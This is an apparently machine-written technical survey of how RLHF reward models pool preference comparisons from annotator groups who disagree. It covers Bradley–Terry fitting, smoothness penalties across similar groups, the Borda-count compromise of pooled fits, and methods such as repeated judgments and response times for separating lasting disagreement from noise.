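# Pooling human preference feedback across groups of annotators with smoothness penalties

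## Preference models, annotator groups and three ways to pool them

Developers train AI chatbots partly on human choices. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A statistical model, called the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any response, and developers train the chatbot further to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

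Annotators, the people who make the choices, do not all want the same thing. If a developer knows their country, age or work setting, for example, it can sort them into groups and model each group separately. But many groups are small, and a model fitted only to a small group is unreliable. A single model fitted to everybody is more stable but may not describe anyone in particular. Smoothness penalties are a compromise in which each group gets its own model, but the fitting procedure penalizes differences between the models of groups that the developer has reason to think are alike.

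Preference data usually consists of comparisons because people find it easier to judge responses than to write them. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF describes how companies collect these comparisons. Some interfaces show two responses with a button for a tie. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale with no middle, so annotators had to favor one response. Most developers then reduce graded answers to a record of which response was preferred. In a typical contract, worth about half a million dollars, the buyer discards much of the first batches. Annotators work from long written instructions that outsiders rarely see. Two groups that worked from different instructions can look as if they differ in values.

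Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example record from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback from about 1,500 people in 75 countries. In this record, models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred the second answer. Few people would choose differently. Annotator groups start to matter when a prompt has no correct answer, such as Lambert's request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish.

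### From choices to scores

Nearly all reward models rest on one assumption about how scores produce choices. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ at

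$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance.

To fit the model, developers choose parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising the log loss,

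$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $y^+$ is the response the annotator chose and $y^-$ the one they passed over. If the model put the chosen response one point ahead, that comparison adds 0.31 to the loss. If it put the chosen response one point behind, the comparison adds 1.31. In practice $r_\theta$ is a pretrained language model whose last layer now outputs a single number. When that layer is linear, so that $r_\theta(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$ for some vector of features $\phi$, fitting it on fixed features is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

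The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same number to the scores of all responses to one prompt leaves every predicted probability unchanged. For example, scores of 5 and 4 predict the same choices as scores of −2 and −3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states as a proposition that the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt separately. A response that scores 5 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 3 on another. Likewise, if a response scores 5 in one group's model and 3 in another's, that does not mean the first group likes it more. Comparisons between groups have to use the gaps between responses to the same prompt, or scores adjusted to a common baseline, for instance by making each prompt's scores average zero.

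Because the model gives each response a single score, the fitted preferences always form a consistent ranking. Fang and colleagues point out that no set of scores can reproduce the preferences of a population that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

### From scores to a policy

The language model, seen as the distribution of responses it gives to each prompt, is called the policy and written $\pi$. Training looks for the policy that earns a high average score without straying far from a starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

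$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The KL term measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and $\tau$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an estimate, and without it the policy would exploit the model's errors. The ideal solution $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$. Here too, a constant added to all of a prompt's scores cancels out. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption.

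Small differences in score can produce large differences in behaviour, so a modest error about what a group prefers can matter a good deal. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one response and 40% the other, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.4. With $\tau = 0.1$, two responses that the starting policy gave equally often end up at odds of about 55 to 1. For this reason, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that seemingly minor errors in the reward model can grow when the policy trains against it.

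### One model, many models, or something between

As Raj (2026) notes in *PEBS*, the standard objective drops the annotator's index, so the log loss above does not record who made each choice. To put an index back, let $g$ label the annotator groups, let $\theta_g$ be the parameters of group $g$'s reward model, and let $L_g(\theta_g)$ be the log loss over that group's comparisons. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) sets up the problem this way, with a Bradley–Terry model and a separate reward function for each type of person.

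There are then three ways to fit the data, with names taken from the statistics of multilevel models. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) explain them clearly in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*. Complete pooling fits one model to everyone's data, so all the $\theta_g$ are equal. Separate fitting, which they call no pooling, estimates each $\theta_g$ from group $g$'s data alone. Partial pooling fits a model for each group but pulls it toward the others, more strongly when the group's own estimate is less certain.

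In an invented example, an assistant gets questions about minor medical complaints. Annotators compare two responses, one that answers directly and one that tells the user to see a doctor. The only parameter for each group $g$ is $\theta_g$, the score gap in favour of the direct answer. Group A is large and has supplied 2,000 comparisons. In the long run it chooses the direct answer 60% of the time, so $\theta_A$ is about 0.4. Group B has supplied 20 comparisons and chooses the direct answer 45% of the time in the long run, so $\theta_B$ is about −0.2.

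Group A's 2,000 comparisons are enough to estimate its gap accurately under any of the three methods, but the methods give different results for group B. An estimate's expected squared error is its variance (how much it varies from one sample to the next) plus the square of its bias (how far off it is on average). When choices are near even, the variance of a gap estimated from $n$ comparisons is about $4/n$, or 0.2 for 20 comparisons. This follows from the information formula that Liu and colleagues give. The partial pooling in this table places B's estimate halfway between its own data and the pooled value.

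| Method | Average estimate for B (truth: −0.20) | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete pooling | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Separate fitting | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Partial pooling, halfway | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Complete pooling gives a very stable estimate for group B, but a badly wrong one, because B supplies only 20 of the 2,020 comparisons. Separate fitting is right on average, but about one sample in four would show a majority of group B preferring the direct answer. The halfway estimate has some bias, but its variance is three quarters lower than that of separate fitting, and it has the smallest error of the three.

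But if only 30% of B's choices had gone to the direct answer, halfway pooling would have nearly doubled the error of separate fitting, from about 0.24 to 0.44. Fairall and Glinnan (2026), in *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, show that with a fixed centre, a halfway estimate beats the group's own only if the squared distance between the group's true value and the centre is less than three times the variance of the group's own estimate. They also stress that pooling can reduce error on average across groups while increasing it for a group that really is unusual. Halfway was an arbitrary choice here. Statisticians have a formula for how much weight to give a group's own data, based on how noisy the data are and how much groups differ.

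Raj's experiment indicates roughly how large these effects are in real data, treating each annotator as a group of one. He trained a shared reward model on PRISM, then fitted a straight line for each of 1,394 participants to convert the model's score into that person's own rating from 0 to 100. On ratings held back from the fit, the typical error was 25.52 points with one line for everybody, 23.73 with a separate line for each person, and 23.33 with partially pooled lines. Most of the gain came from giving people their own lines. Pooling reduced the error by less than another half a point, although it beat separate fitting for 77% of participants. The lines rescale the scores without changing the order of responses, so the share of pairs predicted correctly was 68.34% with or without them. A method that lets groups rank responses differently could improve predictions more, but it also has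 more room for error.

### Linking similar groups

Drawing every group toward one common mean treats all groups as equally alike. Often a developer believes something more specific, say that nurses resemble doctors more than they resemble lawyers. A similarity graph writes such beliefs down. Its nodes are the groups, and a link between groups $g$ and $h$ carries a weight $w_{gh} \ge 0$ that is large when the developer assumes the two are alike and zero when there is no link. The fitting problem becomes

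$$\min_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_G} \;\; \sum_{g} L_g(\theta_g) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{g<h} w_{gh}\,\lVert \theta_g - \theta_h \rVert^2 .$$

The first sum measures how poorly each model fits its own group's choices. The second is the smoothness penalty, which can be written compactly using a matrix called the graph Laplacian. The penalty strength $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second sum relative to the first. Tuck, Barratt and Boyd (2019), in *A Distributed Method for Fitting Laplacian Regularized Stratified Models*, study this objective for general losses and describe what happens at both extremes of $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$, each group's model is fitted separately. As $\lambda$ grows without bound, the method approaches complete pooling, provided that the links connect all the groups. Between these extremes, the same $\lambda$ moves small groups' models more than large groups' models, because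 $L_g$ is a sum over comparisons and therefore counts for much more against the penalty in a group with 2,000 comparisons than in a group with 20.

The objective produces a model even for a group with no data. Tuck and colleagues, for example, sort people by age and sex. If the data include no 37-year-old women, the parameters for them are a weighted average of those for 36- and 38-year-old women and 37-year-old men. This is convenient but a little alarming, because the estimate for these women rests on an assumption that groups linked in the graph are similar, not on their feedback. *Laplacian Kernelized Bandit* (2026), which applies the same kind of penalty to users of an online system, explicitly assumes that linked users have similar reward functions.

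The assumption can hold for some choices in a dataset and not for others. In *Graph-based Methods for Discrete Choice*, Tomlinson and Benson (2022) gave each phone user a separate choice model and penalised differences between the models of users linked in a social network. The penalty improved predictions of app installations by up to 6.8%. Tomlinson and Benson found no evidence that social influence affected which apps the same people then used, which depended mainly on habit. Groups can also share data without a graph, through models that have learned features in common and differ only in how they weight them.

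### Estimating preferences and deciding what to do

The discussion so far covers how to find out what each group prefers. A developer releasing a single assistant must also decide what it should do when the groups prefer different things. People often treat these as one problem, partly because complete pooling appears to solve both.

If groups A and B each supplied a million comparisons, a fixed penalty would hardly matter next to the losses. Partial pooling and separate fitting would both correctly estimate that A favours the direct response by 60 to 40 and B favours caution by 55 to 45. That would solve the estimation problem, but the assistant would still have to decide what to tell a user with a sore throat, and no value of $\lambda$ would help with that decision.

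A very large $\lambda$ yields a single model and so a single ranking of the answers, but that ranking depends on how many comparisons each group supplied. With 2,000 comparisons from A and 20 from B, the pooled model scores the direct answer higher. If the two numbers were swapped, it would score the cautious answer higher, though nobody's preferences had changed. This would be hard to defend as a voting rule, and in most projects nobody chose it deliberately.

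Halpern and colleagues argue that when annotators really disagree, reward modelling involves preference aggregation, the subject of social choice theory, as well as statistical estimation. That theory offers many rules for aggregating preferences. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* notes that different voting rules can pick different winners from the same preferences, which makes the choice of rule a value judgement. Liu and colleagues list an average utility, a utility for each subgroup or person, and a robust aggregate among the possible targets. Giving each group its own assistant avoids part of the conflict, but not where people care about what others receive. For example, someone who wants no one to get instructions for building a bomb is not satisfied by an assistant that withholds them only from him.

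A smoothness penalty can help with the decision indirectly, by giving better estimates of the groups' preferences. It can also hide a disagreement between groups. In the table above, the halfway estimate has the smallest expected error of the three, but on average it puts group B at about 52% for the direct answer, when the true figure is 45%. A developer who took the fitted models as a record of what the groups want would wrongly conclude that both groups favor the direct answer.

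## What a single pooled model learns from people who disagree

Most developers use complete pooling, which means they fit a single reward model to everyone's choices. If everyone wanted the same thing, more data would bring the model's scores closer to what people want. When groups want different things, more data brings the scores closer to a compromise between the groups that depends on the loss function.

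Suppose 70% of annotators prefer response A to response B by a score difference of 1, and the other 30% prefer B by a difference of 4. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, analyse examples of this form. An annotator from the larger group picks A 73% of the time, and one from the smaller group picks A about 2% of the time. Over the whole population, A's share of the choices is

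$$0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-4) \approx 0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.018 \approx 0.517.$$

With enough data, the pooled model scores A about 0.07 points above B. But the average score difference across annotators is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, which favours B. Strengthening the minority's preference hardly helps B in the pooled model. If the minority preferred B by 40 points, the average would fall to −11.3, but A's share of the choices would only fall to 0.512, because an annotator can choose B at most 100% of the time.

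The pooled fit also differs from majority rule. If the larger group made up 60% of annotators, A's share of the choices would be about 45% and B would win, because the larger group prefers A so weakly that it picks B more than a quarter of the time. With these score differences, A wins the pooled fit when the larger group exceeds about 68% of annotators, but A has the higher average score only when that group exceeds 80%.

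Whether B ought to win is a separate question. The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a score difference from how consistently people choose, so a difference of 4 may mean that someone cares a great deal or only that they find the choice easy. Averaging treats these differences as comparable amounts of benefit, which economists call utility. Aouad and colleagues defend the average with a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, which shows that certain conditions on rational choice and equal treatment imply ranking outcomes by the sum of individual utilities. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, defend it on the grounds that comparisons leave the zero level of each group's scores arbitrary and that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of those scores rank responses the same way wherever the zeros are set.

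### Why one set of scores cannot fit a mixed population

For each pair of responses, the only relevant number in a pooled dataset is the share of comparisons that each response wins. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that minimising the log loss finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted shares come closest to the real ones. They measure closeness by KL divergence and weight each pair by how often annotators compared it. The match is exact with two responses, as in the example above, but usually not with three or more.

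Suppose half the annotators have no preference among three responses, and the other half score them 4, 2 and 0. Together they choose the first response over the second 69% of the time, and the second over the third 69% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that matched both figures would have the first beating the third 83% of the time. The real figure is 74%, because the indifferent half still splits evenly. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores predict 65%, 65% and 78%, which is wrong for every pair. Each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, so the misfit comes entirely from mixing them. Shirali and colleagues prove that, in general, a single Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a mixture of Bradley–Terry models.

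Pukdee and colleagues also describe when the model does fit. The choice shares must look as if someone had drawn the preferred and rejected responses independently, each from its own distribution. A developer can arrange this by pairing the outputs of a good generator with those of a bad one. There is no particular reason to expect this pattern in comparisons by a mixed group of people.

### The Borda result

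Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which compromise the pooled fit produces when there are many responses. Hidden context is their term for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. Let $p(a,c)$ be the share of all annotators' comparisons between $a$ and $c$ that $a$ wins. Their argument has three steps and assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and scores free to take any value.

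1. At the minimum of the log loss, a small change in any one score makes no difference to the loss. For the score of response $a$, this condition is

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c).$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$ if $a$ meets every other response once, and the right side is the number $a$ actually gets. So the fit matches each response's total wins, even where it cannot match the individual pairs. In the three-response example, the first response's actual total is 0.69 + 0.74 = 1.43, and its predicted total is 0.65 + 0.78 = 1.43.

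2. Predicted totals rise with scores. If $a$ scores no higher than $b$, then the model predicts that $a$ does no better than $b$ against any third response, and no better than even against $b$ itself. Its predicted total is therefore no larger than $b$'s.

3. Now suppose $a$ really has more wins than $b$. By step 1 its predicted total is also larger, and by step 2 that is possible only if $a$ has the higher score. Ranking responses by score is thus the same as ranking them by total wins.

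A response's average share of wins against the others is its Borda count, named after a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people always choose the response they score higher, the Borda count equals the response's percentile in each person's ranking, averaged across people. It therefore depends only on how many alternatives the response beats for each person, not by how much.

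They illustrate the difference with a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. The information matters enormously to a few users, so including it could give higher average utility. But it could still lose most of its comparisons, in which case the chatbot learns to leave it out. They also point out that discounting strong preferences is sometimes good, since deferring to whoever has the most extreme views could be dangerous. A known weakness of the voting rule is that people can gain by misreporting their preferences, for example by ranking their favourite's main rival last.

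The Borda ranking agrees with the average-utility ranking if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The two rankings can differ when differences between groups are concentrated on particular responses, as they tend to be and as they were with the grants. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups and summaries of three lengths. One group scores short, medium and long summaries 0, 1 and 4, another scores them 4, 1 and 0, and the third scores them 0, 1 and 0. Short and long summaries both average 1.33, and medium ones average 1. Yet the medium summary ranks first under Borda because it wins about 50.3% of its comparisons against each of the others, even though two of the three groups strongly favour another length.

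Because the fit weights pairs by how often they appear, the winner can also depend on which responses the developer sampled, no matter how much data is collected. In another of their examples, one group scores three responses 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group scores them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average. It also comes first in the pooled fit if the third response makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, but at 4% the first response comes first.

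Shirali and colleagues estimated group scores for the answer options in 1,519 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to alter the ranking. The 20% is only a rough guide to what happens in preference data, because the options were survey answers rather than chatbot responses and the group scores came from an assumed choice model.

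Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. They then tested the models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on the harmlessness half and 25.1% for the pooled model. The pooled model was slightly worse than the helpfulness model at predicting which response annotators found more helpful (68.2% against 72.6%). The conflict here was between two sets of instructions, but a pooled model cannot distinguish this from a conflict between two groups of people.

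### What learning the average would require

In general, no loss function can recover the average from anonymous choices. The population in the 70/30 example chooses A 51.7% of the time, and so would a population in which everybody prefers A by 0.07 points. If each comparison comes from a new, unidentified person, the data from the two populations are statistically identical, although the average favours B in the 70/30 population and A in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this impossibility, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous model of choice.

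So the developer needs to know something about who chose what. Shirali and colleagues consider two amounts of information, one small and one very large. The small amount is a record that the same person made two particular choices. If annotators in the 70/30 example judged the pair twice, independently each time, 37% would pick A both times. If everyone had the same weak preference for A, only 27% would, so linked choices carry information about how widely preferences vary. Shirali and colleagues use this information to add an approximate correction to direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy without a separate reward model. In a small simulation with three groups, the correction moved the policy's most likely responses from the middle of the range to the two regions with the highest average scores. It worked better when it was stronger than the theory prescribes.

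With the large amount, a label from every group on every comparison, an exact method is to keep only the unanimous comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a unanimous panel chose $y$ and not $y'$ are $e$ raised to the sum of the members' score differences, so these comparisons reveal the average directly. But unanimity can be extremely rare. A panel of seven people from the larger group in the 70/30 example and three from the smaller would agree about once in 10,000 comparisons, nearly always on B. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any loss that trains the policy directly and reliably finds the best policy must discard every comparison on which the groups disagree.

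The unanimity method was tested on Llama-3-8B, an open language model, with three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium-length text. The ordinary pooled reward model ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the average score, and the unanimity method raised this to 93.9%. But the simulated labels for each pair were redrawn until all three groups agreed, so the comparison doesn't account for the discarded data.

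They suggest fitting a reward model for each group, averaging the scores, and relabeling the data with the averages. This uses all the comparisons, but the group models must be accurate enough to average.

### Two repairs that keep a single model

Other researchers have tried to recover the average without knowing who the annotators are. The impossibility result means they have to add an assumption or another kind of data.

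Aouad and colleagues show that the usual fit gives less weight to people with stronger preferences. They assume that scores are linear in the features and that the feature differences are normally distributed. The pooled estimate then points in the direction of a weighted average of individual preferences, where each person's weight is the average of $p(1-p)$ and $p$ is the probability that they pick the first response. This product is about 0.20 when $p$ is 0.73, but only about 0.02 when $p$ is 0.98.

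Their alternative, the sign estimator, fits scores that put the chosen response first in as many comparisons as possible, regardless of the size of the score differences. The method assumes that individual preferences are spread symmetrically around the average. Then, if the average difference between two responses is zero, every annotator who leans towards one is matched by an annotator who leans equally towards the other, and the choices split evenly. If the average favours one response, that response gets more than half the choices. The majority choice is therefore enough to identify the response with the higher average score.

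The method recovers the order of the responses or, in the linear model, the direction of the average preference but not its strength. It also learns more slowly than standard methods. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data instead of four.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini played 200 personas based on interviews with real Americans and judged 43,834 pairs of responses. Compared with ordinary pooling, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average preference from 63 degrees to 41, and the share of pairs ordered differently from the true average from about 12% to 8%. It also beat a method that sorted annotators into hidden groups. That method helped with two groups but got worse with three or five, perhaps because each group then had too little data. *The Sign Estimator* adds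 tests on real human feedback in its 2026 conference version and again reports better predictions than ordinary pooling.

The 70/30 example breaks the symmetry assumption because 70% of annotators are 1.5 points on one side of the average and 30% are 3.5 points on the other. A gets 51.7% of the choices, so the sign estimator also puts A first. This is a serious limitation because a developer might worry about pooling in just this situation, where a large majority with mild preferences faces a small minority with strong opposing ones.

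*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) drops the symmetry assumption and adds data on how long each choice took. It uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. In it, a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options and decides when the running total reaches one of two thresholds. The stronger the preference, the faster the total moves. If one ignores the times, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

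In the 70/30 example, the smaller group would, under the model, answer in about half the time the larger group takes. Echenique and colleagues derive a formula that turns each choice and its response time into an estimate of that person's score difference. Individual estimates are very noisy, but they are right on average for any strength of preference, so their mean converges on the population average even if each person answers only once. With enough data, that mean would be about −0.5 and B would win. The method also has to estimate the decision threshold, which it assumes is the same for everyone. If some annotators are more cautious than others, the method will treat their slowness as indifference.

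Their test on real people used 13,793 choices by 98 participants between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The estimate came within about 4 degrees of the participants' average preference, compared with 6 or 7 degrees for ordinary pooling, so there was little error left to remove. They have not tested the method on feedback about language models, because the standard datasets do not record response times. Annotators who give such feedback also spend much of their time reading, and reading time has little to do with how strongly they feel. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjusting for this kind of time.

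Even a perfect estimate of the average would not represent the minority. Suppose the 30% preferred B by 2 points instead of 4. The average would then favour A by 0.1, and the policy would lean towards a response that those annotators reject 88% of the time. With the original numbers, the response-time method would rank B first, against the preference of 70% of annotators. A single set of scores has to rank one response first, and nobody can recover either group's preferences from it.

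### Evidence of lost minority judgments

Two small studies from 2026 look at what happens to less common judgments when people combine labels. Neither trained a reward model, so their results apply to pooled preference learning only by analogy.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI responses to 107 prompts on locally contested subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three responses. Three participants marked each response as acceptable or not, and they could accept any number of them. For 85 of the prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two responses, so choosing a single winner would drop at least one response that a majority accepted. Chua and colleagues conclude that disagreement on these subjects often reflects several legitimate points of view. Their example is Malaysia's independence, which some people date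 to 1957, when Malaya became independent, and others to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of the responses they rated (625 of 963), and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. Participants' written reasons are better evidence, since some participants defend a losing response on coherent cultural or practical grounds. The study also compares acceptability with picking one winner, whereas a reward model scores every response. Two responses that people like almost equally get almost equal scores, and the lower-scored one is lost later, if policy training magnifies the small gap.

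In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal by three annotators. Annotators disagreed on 950 of the test posts, and 405 of these (42.6%) were split between hate speech and offensive. If the disagreements were spread evenly over the three possible pairs of labels, at most a third would be split this way. The researchers trained three versions of BERT, an older language model: one on the majority label, one on the proportions of the labels, and one with a separate output for each of 106 annotators, which they averaged to get a prediction.

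The first two versions matched the majority label on about 80% of the posts where annotators agreed and 58% of the posts where they disagreed. The version with separate outputs matched it on 54.5% of the disputed posts. All three matched a minority annotator's label on only about 30% of them. Part of the drop in accuracy comes from the measure itself, since a single changed vote would reverse the majority label on a two-to-one split. A clearer problem with majority labels was overconfidence. When the first version misclassified posts on the boundary between the "hate speech" and "offensive" labels, its average confidence was 0.71, compared with 0.50 for the version with separate outputs. The poor results of that version also suggest that averaging the outputs of group models at the end can erase the minority views they had learned.

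The data don't fully support the title's claim about minority values. HateXplain has no information about its annotators' backgrounds, and Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that, with three labels per post, a lone dissenter may hold a different standard or have misread the post.

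## Telling lasting disagreement from noise

If annotators choose response A over response B 60% of the time, they may all find the two about equally good, and many would answer differently on another day. Or most may firmly prefer A while a large minority firmly prefer B. If the disagreement is noise, the developer should average it out, because separate group models would only fit random variation. If it would reappear when the same people answered again, averaging would erase a real difference. The developer therefore needs to find out which it is before choosing how to pool the feedback.

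Developers have usually treated disagreement among annotators as noise and trained on the majority's choice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) questioned this in *Diverging Preferences*, after studying two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of responses. Annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories under four headings: unclear tasks, response style, refusals and errors. A disagreement could have several causes, and response length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in the responses, such as invented facts, contributed to 14% and 24% respectively. The researchers concluded that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes.

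However, they inferred the causes from the text and did not ask the annotators to judge again. An annotator who picks the short answer on Monday may pick the long one on Thursday, and someone reading the two answers cannot tell whether that annotator's choice would change.

### Three quantities behind one vote share

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what a developer can learn from different kinds of feedback. Take a single pair of responses. On any occasion an annotator prefers A, prefers B or has no strict preference, which covers ties, refusals to choose and responses the person cannot compare. Score these outcomes +1, −1 and 0. An annotator's lean, $m$, is their average score over imagined repeats. Someone who would choose A nine times in ten and B the rest of the time has a lean of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Three quantities then describe the population:

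- the average direction, $\mu$, is the mean of $m$ across annotators;
- lasting disagreement, $\tau$, is the variance of $m$ across annotators;
- the share with no strict preference, $\alpha$, is the average probability of a 0.

If everyone has the same probability of choosing A, $\tau$ is zero, even if their individual choices vary. It reaches its maximum of 1 when half the population always chooses A and the other half always chooses B.

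Most interfaces force a choice, and many datasets do not record who made it. Saravanan and colleagues assume that people with no preference then pick at random with even odds. Their picks add equally to both sides, so

$$P(\text{choose A}) = \frac{1+\mu}{2}.$$

Neither $\tau$ nor $\alpha$ appears in this formula. If A gets 60% of the choices, $\mu$ is 0.2, and further choices of the same kind only make that one estimate more precise. The values that remain possible are

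$$0 \le \alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2.$$

The upper limits exist because an annotator who often has no preference cannot also lean strongly. The proof that every value within the limits can occur uses two populations with the same $\mu$ and $\alpha$. In one, everyone has the same lean, so $\tau$ is zero. The other consists of people who always choose A, people who always choose B and people who never have a preference, which puts $\tau$ at its upper limit. Mixing the two in different proportions gives every value in between. When A gets 60% of the choices, $\tau$ can therefore be anything from 0 to 0.96.

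The four invented populations in this table all choose A 60% of the time.

| Population | Two different annotators disagree | One annotator, asked twice, disagrees | Would use a "no preference" button | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A six times in ten | 48% | 48% | 0% | 0 |
| Everyone prefers A a fifth of the time and otherwise has no preference | 48% | 48% | 80% | 0 |
| 62.5% choose A nine times in ten, 37.5% choose it one time in ten | 48% | 18% | 0% | 0.60 |
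| 42% always choose A, 22% always choose B, 36% have no preference | 48% | 18% | 36% | 0.60 |

With anonymous forced choices, no statistical test can tell any two of these populations apart. Any test will be wrong at least half the time for at least one of the two. Assuming that undecided people pick either response with even odds also makes forced choice look better than it would otherwise. If they tend to pick the longer response, their picks shift $\mu$ as well.

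### Asking the same person twice

Repeats reveal $\tau$ because a lasting preference makes a person agree with themselves more often than with other people. Two different annotators disagree with probability $(1-\mu^2)/2$. An annotator with lean $m$, asked twice, disagrees with their own earlier choice with probability $(1-m^2)/2$. The average of $m^2$ over the population is its squared mean plus its variance, $\mu^2+\tau$, so the average rate of self-disagreement is $(1-\mu^2-\tau)/2$. Subtracting gives

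$$P(\text{different annotators disagree}) - P(\text{same annotator disagrees}) = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

If different annotators disagree 48% of the time and repeats disagree 18% of the time, the difference is 0.30 and $\tau$ is 0.60. Both populations in the lower half of the table fit these figures. To tell them apart, the developer has to let annotators abstain, because repeats do not identify $\alpha$, and abstentions alone do not identify $\tau$.

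In the earlier 70/30 example, different annotators would disagree 50% of the time and the same annotator 29% of the time.

Saravanan and colleagues turn their three quantities into a rule. If $\alpha$ is above a threshold, the developer should collect better feedback. If $\alpha$ is low, the developer should keep the differences between people when $\tau$ is above a threshold and average them out when $\tau$ is also low. They tested the rule on three kinds of simulated comparisons, one for each action, that looked identical under forced choice. With forced choices alone, the rule did little better than guessing. With repeats added, it found the cases of lasting disagreement but missed the ones that called for better feedback. With abstentions instead of repeats, it found the cases needing better feedback but could not tell lasting disagreement from noise. It recovered all three actions reliably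 only with both repeats and abstentions. The tests use synthetic data built from the same constructions as the proofs, so they confirm the algebra but do not show how real annotators behave.

The method's main assumption is that a person's two answers are independent once their lean is fixed. Annotators could break this assumption by remembering their first answer. They would then agree with themselves too often, and the estimate of $\tau$ would be too high. A high $\tau$ can also come from differences in interpretation rather than values. For example, annotators who read "helpful" as "informative" will consistently disagree with those who read it as "supportive". Better instructions might remove that disagreement, while training a separate reward model for each reading would preserve it.

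### Choosing among three responses

If the developer cannot go back to the same people for repeats, they can instead ask each person one question with more options. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, assume that each person's scores are a weighted sum of known features of the response, with weights that differ between people. They show that if each person makes only one choice between two responses, the developer cannot learn how those weights vary, even with unlimited people. In their counterexample, half the people have some set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, so every pair of responses splits 50/50, whatever the weights are.

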